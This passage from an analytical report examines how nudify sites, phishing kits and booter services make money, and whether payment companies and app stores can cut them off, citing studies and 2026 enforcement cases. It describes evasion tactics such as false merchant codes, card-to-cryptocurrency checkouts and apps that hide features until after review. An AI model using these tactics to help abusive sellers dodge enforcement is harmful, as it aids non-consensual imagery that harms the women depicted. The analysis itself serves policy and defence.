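Referral rewards do not seem to have mattered much in spam. McCoy and colleagues found that the top affiliates earned almost all of their income from their own sales, and very little from the 5% they received on people they had recruited. A skilled spammer had little reason to help a competitor for such a small share. Customers of phishing services also have little reason to recruit others, because a company that has just caught one fraudster's email will be on guard against the next. Users of nudify sites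 do not compete with each other, so they give up only some privacy when they invite someone.

Both nudify and fraud services have resellers, but the evidence is thinner for fraud. Cisco Talos examined a control panel belonging to an EvilTokens affiliate, so the service had partners as well as direct customers. A Microsoft lawyer called RaccoonO365 "the fast-food franchise version of cybercrime". The sellers of EvilTokens and RaccoonO365 kept the difficult technical work and let others look for victims. Nudify sites have the same arrangement with people who buy access to their models.

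Trust is a bigger obstacle for fraud services than for nudify sites. A nudify site can show visitors something that looks like the finished product within seconds, but the buyer of a fraud kit learns whether it works only after paying for it and using it on real people. Sellers also have to worry about who their buyers are. Both problems push fraud services towards closed groups, established forum accounts and escrow, all of which slow growth. SpamIt's results suggest that a seller can do well this way, with fewer but more productive partners.

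The phishing services charged for subscriptions, as did eight of the 14 chatbots. This supports part of the reasonable expectation that customers who make money from a tool will pay through subscriptions or a share of their profits, and that free quotas will matter less to them. But nudify sites also sell subscriptions, so the two markets differ little in how they charge. They differ more in price and in how willing sellers are to let people try the product for free.

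Profit-sharing is common only where the seller can see the profits. The pharmacy programmes took customers' payments themselves, so they knew how much each affiliate had brought in and could pay out 30% to 40% of it. The seller of an ordinary phishing kit cannot reliably find out what a customer did with a stolen password, and the customer has good reason to play it down, so a fixed fee avoids disputes over how much the customer made. Pricing may change as services like EvilTokens do more of the work after the break-in. A seller whose AI has read the stolen inboxes knows which ones are valuable, and could charge more for those or keep them for itself.

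AkiraBot and the fake patriot do not fit the pattern, since neither operator seems to have sold the AI tool to anyone. Each kept the tool and made money from what it promoted. These operations grow by sending more messages, and they are limited by the supply of accounts, the filters and the number of people who fall for the offer.

Fraud services look strongest at repeat sales, because a customer who is making money has a reason to renew every month. Pharmacy customers also came back, which McCoy and colleagues took as evidence that the shops were not pure scams. But fraud customers do not always stay with one seller. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) attributes the rise of that phishing kit to the disruption of two popular rivals, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) describes attackers in general switching services in the same way. Tycoon2FA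 seems to have gained many of its customers without free trials, referral credits or a large advertising budget, because they already wanted a phishing kit and needed a new seller.

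## Can payment companies cut off the money?

When one phishing kit disappears, its customers can switch to another, but every seller needs a way to take their money. Nudify services need an easy way, because they sell credits for $10 or $20 to people who may want only one picture, and some will give up if paying takes much effort. Without that revenue, a service cannot fund more free trials.

### How a card payment works

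A card payment involves five parties: the buyer, the bank that issued the buyer's card, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, the merchant's bank, and the merchant. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe how a payment passes between them. (McCoy also led the study of the leaked pharmacy accounts.)

1. The buyer types a card number into the merchant's website.
2. The merchant sends the card details and the price to its own bank, usually through a payment processor.
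3. The merchant's bank passes the request across the card network to the buyer's bank.
4. The buyer's bank looks at the amount, the money available, the country of the merchant's bank and a code for the merchant's line of business. It then approves or declines the payment.
5. If it approves, it reserves the money, and the merchant's bank tells the merchant that the sale can go ahead.
6. About a day later, the buyer's bank transfers the money to the merchant's bank.

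Several companies in this chain can refuse a merchant. The merchant's bank or the processor can turn down an application or close an account. The buyer's bank can decline one payment, or every payment to a particular foreign bank. Card networks deal with banks rather than merchants, so they act by fining the merchant's bank or, in the worst case, stopping it from offering merchant accounts.

The merchant's bank has its own reason to be careful, because it has to refund customers who dispute their payments if the merchant has vanished. Banks therefore charge risky businesses more, sometimes 10% or more of each sale, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. At that rate, a merchant with sales of $100,000 a month and a 180-day holdback would have about $60,000 held by the bank, and could lose all of it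 if the bank closed the account over illegal sales.

With PayPal and similar wallets, fewer companies handle each payment because the buyer and the merchant can both hold accounts with the same company. That company can stop new payments and freeze the merchant's balance at the same time.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which suppliers' loss would hurt the spam trade most. From August to October 2010 they collected almost a billion links, mostly from spam emails. They visited the websites, grouped them by the sales programme behind them, and tried to buy something from each major programme. Banks approved 76 of their 120 attempted purchases. The issuer of their prepaid cards then showed them which bank had received each payment.

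Only 13 banks handled the 76 payments. Three of them served more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, with each programme weighted by the amount of spam it sent.

Other suppliers were concentrated too. One registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the addresses in the spam. But a seller could replace a web address for less than a dollar and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no middleman willing to open one in less than five days. This makes banks a much more promising chokepoint than registrars or web hosts.

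Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many programmes still used the same bank. Nearly all of those that had switched had moved to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

In the original study, Levchenko and colleagues only modelled a payment cut-off, although Gibson and colleagues write that researchers halted a spam network by identifying its three banks. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card-issuing banks could refuse online payments, in the relevant lines of business, to the few banks that served spammers. Researchers could update the list of those banks with a handful of test purchases, faster than sellers could find new ones.

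### What complaints to the card networks achieved

Real cut-offs began soon afterwards. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for high-risk merchants and raised its fines. Around the same time, well-known brand owners started sending the card networks evidence that particular websites were selling counterfeits of their products. The network would identify the merchant's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

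McCoy and colleagues were already buying from this kind of seller, so they could watch what happened. Over two years they made 429 successful purchases from 40 programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the merchant account disappeared within 30 days.

What the seller did next is the harder test. The table compares accounts that drew a complaint with accounts that went unused for other reasons.

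| What the researchers found at their next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller had moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but had much less effect on whether sellers could still take cards at all. The difference between 18% and 21% is far too small to be meaningful with 48 accounts. Moving was still expensive, because the old bank could keep the money it had held back, often more than $1 million, and the seller lost sales while looking for a new bank.

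For counterfeit software, no further purchase succeeded after complaints about six of 16 accounts, compared with four of 32 for medicines. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support them. One programme told its promoters in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A participant on a Russian-speaking forum wrote that all such programmes had closed.

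McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large software company complained about every programme and then about each new account the programmes opened. A bank that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept a customer certain to draw a complaint within weeks. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, so two programmes survived by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands, whose owners did not complain.

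Medicine sellers had more money and adapted better. Some demanded proof of identity, which helped keep out researchers and investigators but also put off real customers. One promoter complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others disguised what they were selling by using false business codes. Close to 90% of medicine payments carried the correct code in 2010, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one. The false codes helped sellers hide, but gave any bank that noticed them an immediate reason to close the account.

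The data end in mid-2012, about eight months after the software campaign began. They show that constant pressure can suppress a trade for that long, but not whether the sellers returned when the pressure eased.

### PayPal and the attack services

Booters are paid services that knock people offline by flooding their internet connections with traffic. In some ways, their customers are more like nudify customers than pill buyers are. Booter customers need no technical skill, subscriptions start at about $10 a month, and most targets are home connections and gaming servers, which suggests that many attacks are personal.

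Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, studied an attempt to cut booter services off from PayPal. They checked 23 booters daily for more than six weeks to identify the PayPal accounts each one used, then reported those accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated them, froze those that broke its rules and looked for others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Services able to take PayPal on a given day | 70–80% | About 50% within two days, then a low of 10%, then 10–30% |
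| Share of the time that PayPal was unavailable | 20% | 63% |
| Average life of a PayPal account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Number of accounts the services used | 119 | 133 |

Seven of the 23 services closed, and some said they did so because they lost money in frozen accounts. Most of the others added Bitcoin or another way to pay. But many also kept opening new PayPal accounts, even though they lost the balance each time PayPal froze one. Karami and colleagues argue that they would probably not have taken that risk if the alternatives had brought in as much money.

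Leaked internal records from vDOS, one of the largest services, show the effect over a longer period. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyses the records, which cover more than $597,000 in revenue. They run from July 2014 to July 2016, according to *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that revenue peaked at more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted and had dropped to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record. The peak came in mid-2015, so revenue was probably still about half its peak a year after PayPal acted.

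Without a comparable service that kept PayPal, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the payment ban and how much from competitors. In early 2015, Karami and colleagues had estimated revenue of about $24,700 a month for a service they abbreviated to VDO, very probably vDOS. PayPal's action may therefore have reversed several months of rapid growth, but vDOS was still taking payments when hackers stole its database and police arrested the people who ran it.

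### How nudify sites take payment

Cards brought in more than 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy that McCoy and colleagues cite, so sellers had a lot to lose if they could no longer take card payments. Nudify sites already depend less on cards. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, although the paper's discussion says 16. Five accepted only cryptocurrency, and four offered a 10% to 20% discount for using it.

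That leaves 15 sites that still accepted some other form of payment. Eight took PayPal, seven took credit cards, three took Apple's wallet and two took Patreon, a site where fans pay creators. One took decorative items from video games. As Karami and colleagues reasoned about booters, sites that take PayPal risk losing their balance, so they presumably accept it because many customers would not pay with cryptocurrency.

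ISD looked for the names and logos of payment companies on its 181 sites in spring 2026. It found Square on 39, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. ISD did not check whether the sites could take these payments, which a logo alone does not prove. It followed payments further on 28 of the sites and found that some card checkouts paid the seller in cryptocurrency. The buyer sees an ordinary card form, but an intermediary takes the card payment and sends cryptocurrency to the site.

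The card network presumably records a payment to the intermediary and none to the nudify site, so a ban on nudify merchants would miss the sale. But the intermediary still needs a bank and a card network to take cards. If a few intermediaries handle most of these sales, they could be the equivalent of the three banks behind the spam.

ISD traced payments only as far as the processor. Identifying the banks would mean repeating the *Click Trajectories* exercise by buying from every site and recording which intermediary and bank received the money. Buying from all 181 sites once a month at $20 a purchase would cost about $43,000 a year, plus staff. There is a real objection to giving money to people who sell abuse, but these purchases would add very little to their income.

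Nudify sellers would also find it hard to keep test buyers out. The pharmacies screened customers by demanding identity documents, which some people who wanted pills were willing to send, but someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague is much less likely to send them.

### Telegram Stars and recruited go-betweens

Bots on Telegram can avoid card checkouts by taking Telegram Stars, the in-app currency. At least four of the 28 sites that ISD studied closely also accepted Stars. Some bots accept only in-app payment, which also suits customers who don't want to give an anonymous bot their card number.

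Apple or Google charges the customer for Telegram's Stars but has no obvious way of knowing where the customer will spend them. Telegram is best placed to stop the payment because it runs the system in which the bot receives the Stars. Apple and Google forbid apps that make non-consensual nudes, and they could demand that Telegram close such bots as a condition of selling Stars. But refusing to sell Stars at all would harm the many people who use them for other things.

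ISD also found a site with more than a million visitors a month that recruits people to collect money for it. Customers pay these go-betweens through apps meant for sending money to friends, and the go-betweens forward the money to the site, presumably after taking a share. The site advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Payment apps should be able to spot a go-between's account from its payments alone, without knowing anything about nudify services. A go-between who keeps 10% (an assumed share) and earns $1,000 to $5,000 a month has to handle $10,000 to $50,000. At $20 a customer, that is 500 to 2,500 payments a month from strangers into one personal account. Even with a 30% share, it would be at least 167. The site can recruit replacements, but each one costs it money, has to trust it, and takes the legal risk of having their name on the account.

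This arrangement is good evidence that other forms of payment are not enough. The site already accepts 12 cryptocurrencies, and its owners would not recruit strangers to collect cash if customers were happy to pay with those.

### Who would complain?

In the software campaign, a wealthy company had a financial reason to make test purchases month after month. The women shown in fake nudes can't afford to do that, and they usually can't find out which site made the picture. Someone else would have to make the purchases, such as a regulator, a charity or the payment companies themselves.

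On 22 August 2025, US state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, asking each company to describe how it finds and removes sellers of deepfake tools and content, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). They argued that companies "should be actively working to identify and remove" such sellers, not just acting on reports.

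The National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025) confirms that the signatories came from 44 states and three territories. The trade publication Payments Dive reported that the attorneys general of Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Kansas, Montana and Texas did not sign. A spokesperson for Florida's attorney general said that more needed to be done and that Florida was doing it.

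A letter like this does not compel anyone to act. Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases when it saw them or someone reported them. By that description, Mastercard relies mostly on reports, which is close to what the attorneys general wanted to change. The other five companies did not immediately comment. In May 2026, the campaign group UltraViolet (2026) cited the attorneys general's letter in its own letter about deepfake abuse apps.

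Comparing sites before and after the letter gives a misleading impression of success. Gibson and colleagues found PayPal on eight of 20 sites (40%) in 2024, while ISD found it on 11% of its sites in 2026. But Gibson and colleagues opened each checkout by hand, whereas ISD scanned sites automatically and included general photo editors. ISD's scan also found mentions of cryptocurrency on only 13% of sites, compared with 85% in the earlier study, so it clearly missed a lot. A count of the merchants each company had removed, along with what happened to their sales, would be evidence of a real effect, and is roughly what the attorneys general asked for.

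The legal basis for a complaint is also less clear than in a trademark case. Mastercard's statement refers to unlawful activity, but a tool that can make illegal images is not illegal everywhere. In the United Kingdom, making a fake nude of an adult without consent is a crime, so a complaint about a site that advertises this should be easy to support. Elsewhere, the card network may have to rely on its own rules, which can be broader than the law.

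### How much of the money would have to stop?

The worked example gives a rough target. At baseline, 20 of every 1,000 sign-ups pay, and the service makes $158. If it loses ten of those customers to payment trouble, each worth $9.40, it still makes $64.

To remove the remaining $64 profit, payment companies would have to stop about 84% of sales, because just over three customers cover the cost of the free images. Higher fees alone would not remove it, since with 20 customers, payment costs could rise from 10% to almost 50% of the price before the service lost money.

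The 84% figure leaves out the cost of staff and software development, and a service with these fixed costs is much easier to close. Suppose a service has 50,000 sign-ups a month and fixed costs of $5,000 a month. Before fixed costs, it makes $7,900 a month at baseline but only $3,200 if half its customers stop paying, so it would then lose $1,800 a month. A 31% fall in sales would be enough to wipe out its profit. A service with few fixed costs, such as a bot that one person runs on a free model, can survive a much bigger drop.

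Sellers can also cut their costs. Giving each visitor one free image instead of three would reduce the cost of free images from $30 to $10 per 1,000 sign-ups, and payment companies would then have to stop 95% of sales. However, a smaller trial would probably persuade fewer people to buy.

A fall in sales slows a service's growth well before it removes the profit. At baseline, a service without affiliates could spend up to about 32 cents on adverts for each sign-up. With half as many paying customers, that limit drops to about 14 cents. If adverts cost 20 cents a sign-up, the service can still serve people who find it on their own, but it can no longer afford to advertise for more. Payment companies would then have stopped it from growing through advertising without shutting it down.

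### Would cryptocurrency put buyers off?

If payment companies blocked card and wallet payments completely, sales would depend on how many customers were willing to pay with cryptocurrency. Two estimates of this, both based on booters, are very different.

The higher one comes from Lizard Stresser, a service that accepted only Bitcoin. Of its 12,935 registered users, 176 paid, or about 1.4%. At two other services that took PayPal at least some of the time, 15% and 23% of users paid. Lizard Stresser's share was more than 90% lower than either, a gap that would be enough to make the service in the worked example unprofitable.

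But payment was not the only difference. The group behind Lizard Stresser had advertised it by knocking the PlayStation and Xbox networks offline at Christmas in 2014, so many people may have registered out of curiosity. The records also cover only its first two weeks, and some users might have paid later. Karami and colleagues, who mention the publicity, do have some direct evidence that payment mattered, because users said they wanted to pay with PayPal in 42 of the 225 support requests.

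The lower estimate comes from vDOS, whose revenue fell by about half after PayPal acted. It corresponds to the case in which the nudify service still makes $64. The vDOS figure may be the better guide because it compares the same service before and after PayPal acted. But some PayPal payments may have continued after the action began, so the figure probably understates the effect of a complete cut-off.

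Having to pay in cryptocurrency could put off nudify customers more easily than booter customers. Renewals brought in 45% of one booter's subscription revenue, and a regular customer has to learn to use Bitcoin only once. Somebody who wants one picture has to find a cryptocurrency service, often prove their identity to it and buy the coins, all for a $10 pack of credits. Teenagers would find this especially hard. The 10% to 20% discounts for paying in cryptocurrency also suggest that some customers need a reason to use it, although sellers may offer the discounts just to avoid the high fees and holdbacks that come with cards.

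On the other hand, nudify customers have a reason to want privacy, because a card statement can reveal the purchase to a partner or parent, or become evidence in a criminal case. Five of the sites in the Gibson study accepted only cryptocurrency, so some sellers can evidently stay in business that way, at least for a while. Bitcoin is also much more familiar than it was in 2015, and the payment companies these sites now use have made it simpler to pay with.

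The card checkouts that ISD found affect this estimate most because they let buyers pay by card while the seller receives cryptocurrency, which removes nearly all the difficulty that a ban is supposed to create. A ban that covered only merchants who say they sell fake nudes would probably reduce the sites' sales by less than half. If the card networks also acted against the intermediaries behind these checkouts, and Telegram stopped bots from taking Stars, the loss could approach the 84% in the worked example.

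### The risk to lawful adult content

Payment companies already treat pornography as a high-risk business, and many banks refuse to serve it at all. Pressure to remove nudify sites could make payment companies stricter with people who sell lawful sexual content, such as performers who film only themselves. A processor that charges 10% earns $2 on a $20 sale, and a fine or a scandal could cost it far more, so it has a financial reason to refuse every merchant that resembles a nudify site. Refused merchants lose the income and usually have nobody to appeal to.

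Payment companies have cut off whole sites before. In 2020 Visa and Mastercard announced that they would stop processing payments on Pornhub because of videos showing sexual assault, according to Missoula Current. The problem was serious, but a ban on a whole site also stops payments for its lawful videos. In 2025 a card processor cut off Civitai, a platform where people share AI image models. Some of its models can imitate real people, but many others have nothing to do with sex or anyone real.

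The attorneys general link to a report on the Civitai case as an example of welcome action by payment companies. They also write that they respect the companies' free speech rights under the US First Amendment, and they limit their request to deepfake tools and content. That limit is clear, but it is harder to apply to a platform with thousands of models from different people, because a processor can only keep or drop the whole business.

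Gibson and colleagues propose judging a site by the function it advertises instead of by whether it is sexual. Nineteen of the 20 sites they studied explicitly specialised in undressing women and used phrases such as "AI undressing", which an ordinary adult site would have little reason to use. Payment companies could look for these phrases in a site's text, search terms and adverts. This test would not flag a performer who sells her own videos or an AI tool that makes sexual pictures of invented characters.

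The test is probably fair to lawful sellers, but sellers of abuse can learn to pass it too. Gibson and colleagues found that the sites' vocabulary was still changing, and adverts on Meta's platforms have already moved from "undress" to vaguer promises. A word list would catch the sites that describe their services honestly, which are also the easiest for customers to find through search. If those sites had to use vaguer language, they would lose some visitors even if they kept their accounts.

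For the rest, a payment company would have to check what the tool does. It could upload an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, as the Tech Transparency Project did with phone apps, and see whether the site undresses her. The check uses no real person's photo, takes a few minutes, and gives the company a specific reason to show a merchant who appeals. It would also catch general photo editors that can undress people but never advertise it. Their owners may not have intended this, so a warning with a deadline would be fairer than closing their accounts immediately.

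## Can app stores keep these services out?

Apple and Google could check for these services more easily than any card network could, because they review apps before publishing them and can remove them at any time. Both companies forbid apps that make fake nudes, but researchers still found such apps in both stores throughout 2026.

App store rules have no effect on the nudify websites that ISD counted, because a website can open without anyone's approval. The rules do matter for phone apps, which are probably the easiest way for a teenager to reach these services.

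### What a store supplies

Getting an app into one of the two stores helps a seller find customers, because people who search the store for what they want see a list of matching apps. Many of them will install an app from Apple's store that they would never download from an unknown site, and a low age rating reassures parents.

The store also sells adverts in its search results to developers who bid for a search term. It handles payment too, and the customer's card is already on file, so buying credits takes one tap. The card statement typically shows a charge from Apple rather than from a nudify app. Telegram bots that accept Stars offer the same convenience.

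In return, the stores take up to 30% of what customers spend inside an app, or $6 on a $20 pack of credits, according to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*. If a 30% commission replaces the 10% payment cost in the worked example, a seller without affiliates keeps $238 per 1,000 sign-ups instead of $318, so it can spend about 24 cents per sign-up on adverts instead of 32. For that higher cost, the seller gets customers who might never have found or trusted a website.

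Apple and Google have a conflict of interest because they earn more commission when nudify apps sell more. In April, the Tech Transparency Project asked both companies what they do with the revenue from apps that break their rules, and neither answered. Still, even a 30% commission on the $117 million that apps on the group's January list had taken in over their lifetimes would be about $35 million, which is small for companies of this size.

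A bigger incentive for loose checks is probably that closer ones cost money and delay every developer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Loose checks cost little until somebody complains, and the stores pay nothing when journalists and campaigners find the bad apps for them.

### Three rounds of tests in 2026

The Tech Transparency Project published its first results in January. It found 55 "nudify" apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*. Google's rules already barred apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Apple's rules were vaguer, banning "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy".

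After the group and the broadcaster CNBC contacted them, each company removed more than two dozen apps, about half of its list. Developers of some other apps raised the age rating instead, which may keep some children from using the tool but doesn't protect the women in the photos.

In its April round of testing, *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project examined whether the stores lead people to these apps. Using new accounts with no history, researchers searched each store for seven terms and tested the top ten results, using only the free features where an app had any.

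| April 2026 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Different apps in the results | 46 | 49 |
| Apps that could undress a woman in a photo | 18 (39%) | 20 (41%) |
| Adverts for such apps | Top result in 3 of 7 searches | A carousel in 2 of 7 searches |
| Apps removed by the time of publication | 15 | 7 |

The stores' autocomplete also suggested several new search terms that led to more nudify apps. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors to install them. An AppleInsider reporter repeated the test on one app that Apple had advertised and was able to swap a face into an explicit video without signing in, paying or seeing a warning.

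An ordinary search engine would be expected to return apps for undressing people when someone searches for "undress". Apple and Google therefore already had a list of apps likely to break their rules, ranked by relevance, and could have tested them in that order. Neither company explained how the apps had passed review.

Some developers seem not to have known what their apps could do, including one in Istanbul that said it had been unaware of the problem and had added safeguards. Others disputed that there was a problem. A lawyer for one app, which had templates of women in bikinis and on magazine covers, said Google had investigated after the January report and found the app in full compliance. Google's rules forbid "minimally clothed" people in sexually suggestive poses, so whether a bikini picture of a real colleague breaks them depends on the pose and the reviewer's judgment.

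The October round, reported in the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), tested what a child can reach. The researchers opened two Apple accounts and two Google accounts, all for a 13-year-old boy in the United States. On one Apple account and one Google account, they switched on parental controls, which limited the boy to apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and required a parent's approval for every download and purchase. They searched for 14 terms on each account, then downloaded and tested the first 15 results, including adverts.

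Between them, the four accounts could get 135 apps that undressed people, swapped faces onto naked bodies or made similar images. Both stores showed the boy adverts for such apps. With parental controls on, the Apple account still downloaded 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A real parent might have refused some of these downloads, but would have little reason to refuse an app rated 13 and described as a "photo editor".

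Age ratings are the weak point because they rely on what developers report about their own apps. Google said in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings in its store, but developers still answer the questions that determine them. A developer whose app makes fake nudes has a strong incentive to describe it as a harmless editor, since an honest answer would lose the app its teenage customers and possibly its listing.

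Apps that the stores had removed also kept working on the researchers' test phones. Removal stops new downloads, but people who already have the app keep it. A service that depends on repeat purchases may earn more from these existing users than from the next month's new ones.

### Apps that changed after approval

In November 2026, AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED exposed a network of apps disguised as tools for pet portraits, hairstyles, language lessons or workouts. People who installed one from its ordinary store page saw only those functions. But some who arrived through a Facebook or Instagram advert saw a different interface, which put real people from uploaded photos into sexual images and videos. Some of its templates depicted rape.

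*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the AI Forensics report *Advertised by Design*, says that the group's Paul Bouchaud started by examining the code of one styling app on Google Play. Related websites then led to 444 app records. On 11 September 2026, 27 of these apps were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store.

The apps in the other records, roughly nine in ten, were not on sale that day. Apple and Google may have removed many of them, the operators may have withdrawn others, and some may never have reached a store. WIRED, quoted by the software developer Tsai (2026) in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, found that the network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

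Those figures suggest that an app stayed on sale for roughly five to six weeks on average. At a steady pace, 444 apps in a year is about 8.5 a week, and dividing the 48 apps on sale by that rate gives the average life in weeks. The true figure is longer if many of the records never became real listings, and shorter if some of the 48 are the same app in both stores. Either way, the operators seem to have treated each app as disposable.

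According to Gangwar, Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that their developers had later replaced the approved web content with pornography. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the web domains. Google had already removed most of the apps in question from its own store before WIRED asked, and did not comment.

Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts with links to the domains and had blocked 209 apps from advertising. It also said it had banned the operator in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). Yet AI Forensics linked 84,000 adverts to the network, all dating from January 2026 onwards. If AI Forensics is right, the ban did not last.

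Disguise also costs the seller money, because people who search a store for "undress" won't choose a pet-portrait app. The seller loses the free customers that store search brings and has to buy them through adverts. At the 24 cents per sign-up in the worked example, a modest rise in advertising costs would make such an app unprofitable. A disguised app also has to escape detection by both the store and Meta, while an undisguised one only has to escape detection by the store.

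*Meta a diffusé des publicités pour une IA de l'App Store* (Loupia, August 2026) describes an App Store app whose adverts on Meta's platforms included an AI-made pornographic video of a woman who closely resembled an American politician. The adverts disappeared after WIRED asked about them, and Apple removed the app a few days later. A reviewer at Apple or Meta would have known from that advert alone what the app was for.

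### Ordinary apps without a safeguard

Many of the apps that can make fake nudes are ordinary face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another's body for a joke. They can also put it on a naked body unless the developer blocks this. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swap apps in the two stores and tested the 155 that met their criteria. Of those, 109 (70%) put a face onto a nude body, Indicator reports, and another 16 blocked only some of the attempts.

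The remaining 30 apps presumably refused every time. They show that a small developer can build a face-swap app with a working block. Stores could require all face-swap apps to have one, as they already require apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material.

Banning the whole category would remove many harmless apps, while banning only those that advertise undressing would miss nearly all of the 109. As with payment accounts, giving developers a deadline to fix their apps seems fairer than removing the apps immediately. The Istanbul developer's reply in April suggests that some would make the fixes quickly.

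### The rules and the legal threat

Apple's removals in July 2026 followed cease-and-desist letters that David Chiu, the City Attorney of San Francisco, sent to Apple and Google in the middle of that month. The letters named 13 face-swap and nudify apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026).

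The argument for holding the app stores liable was about the payments they process. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) explains that California law covers companies that knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid or abet, the making of non-consensual deepfake pornography. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them, so a case about processing the money may be easier to win than one about hosting the app. On this theory, the stores are liable because they take a commission, which also gives them a reason to be lenient.

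Chiu also wrote in his letters that the companies had known about their role in the payments for almost a year. He was probably referring to the letter that attorneys general sent to payment companies in August 2025. That letter may make it harder for either company to claim in court that it didn't know.

The city gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation, TechSpot reported. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. Counting each of the 13 apps as one violation would bring a minimum penalty of $325,000, which is negligible for either company, while counting each purchase would bring at least $250 million for 10,000 purchases. Chiu also asked both companies to stop processing payments for the developers and to repeat their reviews to keep replacement apps from appearing.

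Google said it had removed all five apps, suspended hundreds of others with nudifying features and restricted search terms such as "nudify". Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts and said it was contacting four other developers. The deadline passed in mid-August. In December, Sherman, who campaigns for legal action against the stores, reviewed the state enforcement efforts and mentioned lawsuits over Grok but none against Apple or Google.

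Pressure from others has not led to a legal case either. In May, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies. Senators have since questioned the companies.

Apple changed its rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the tests with the boy's accounts. The guidelines now explicitly forbid apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery. They also tighten the ban on hidden, dormant or undocumented features, including those a developer reveals only after approval. Apple may have been drafting the changes for months, so the three-day gap is better evidence that the request affected when Apple published them than that it prompted them.

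Apple's announcement says that nudification apps and hidden features were already against its rules. Tsai finds it telling that Apple responded to a failure of enforcement by strengthening its guidelines. Sherman considers the change a minimum, with room to do more.

Comparing the two stores gives a rough test of whether the wording of their rules matters. By January, Google's rules named undressing apps and Apple's did not, yet in April about 40% of the tested results in each store could undress a woman. In October, more of the apps got past Google's parental controls than past Apple's. Apple's clearer rule will help it justify removals to developers, but Google's experience gives little reason to expect that the rule will reduce the number of such apps.

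### Do removals work?

The record of 2026 can support an optimistic reading or a pessimistic one.

| Month | Who raised the apps | Apple's response | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project, CNBC | Removed more than two dozen | Removed more than two dozen |
| April | Tech Transparency Project, Bloomberg | Removed 15 | Removed 7, with more to follow |
| July | San Francisco City Attorney | Removed 3 of 8, contacted four other developers | Removed all 5 |
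| August | WIRED | Removed 1 | (App Store case) |
| October | Tech Transparency Project | Changed its rules | Suspended apps, restricted search terms |
| November | AI Forensics, WIRED | Removed 19 | Had already removed most |

Every Apple removal in the table followed research by outsiders, which is the main evidence that the stores respond to bad publicity rather than look for the apps themselves. But the table can include only public cases, so it would omit any nudify apps that Apple rejected at review. Google's hundreds of suspensions and its early action against the disguised network suggest that Google, at least, does some searching of its own.

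ISD's searches are the best evidence that enforcement can work. In March 2026, its researchers easily found nudify apps in both stores by searching for terms that sellers commonly use. By June, the same searches no longer returned the apps, and ISD concluded that both stores had acted.

The action may have been narrower than it sounds. By July, Google had mentioned restricting search terms, and by October both stores had blocked the most obvious ones. An app missing from those searches may have been removed, or it may still be available to anyone who searches for "AI photo editor". Four months after ISD's June searches, the boy's accounts could still reach 135 apps.

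Blocking searches for words like "undress" still has some value, because the people who type them are the most likely to want a fake nude, and they now find nothing. An app can still be found if it describes itself vaguely, but then it reaches mostly people who wanted something else. The stores have therefore made it harder for open sellers to reach customers, but have had much less effect on general-purpose and disguised apps, which don't depend on those words.

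Nobody can yet tell how much abuse the removals prevented. The Tech Transparency Project published only lifetime totals. Monthly downloads for the apps on its January list, before and after the removals, would give a much better answer, and an analytics firm such as AppMagic should be able to provide them.

### Checking apps after approval

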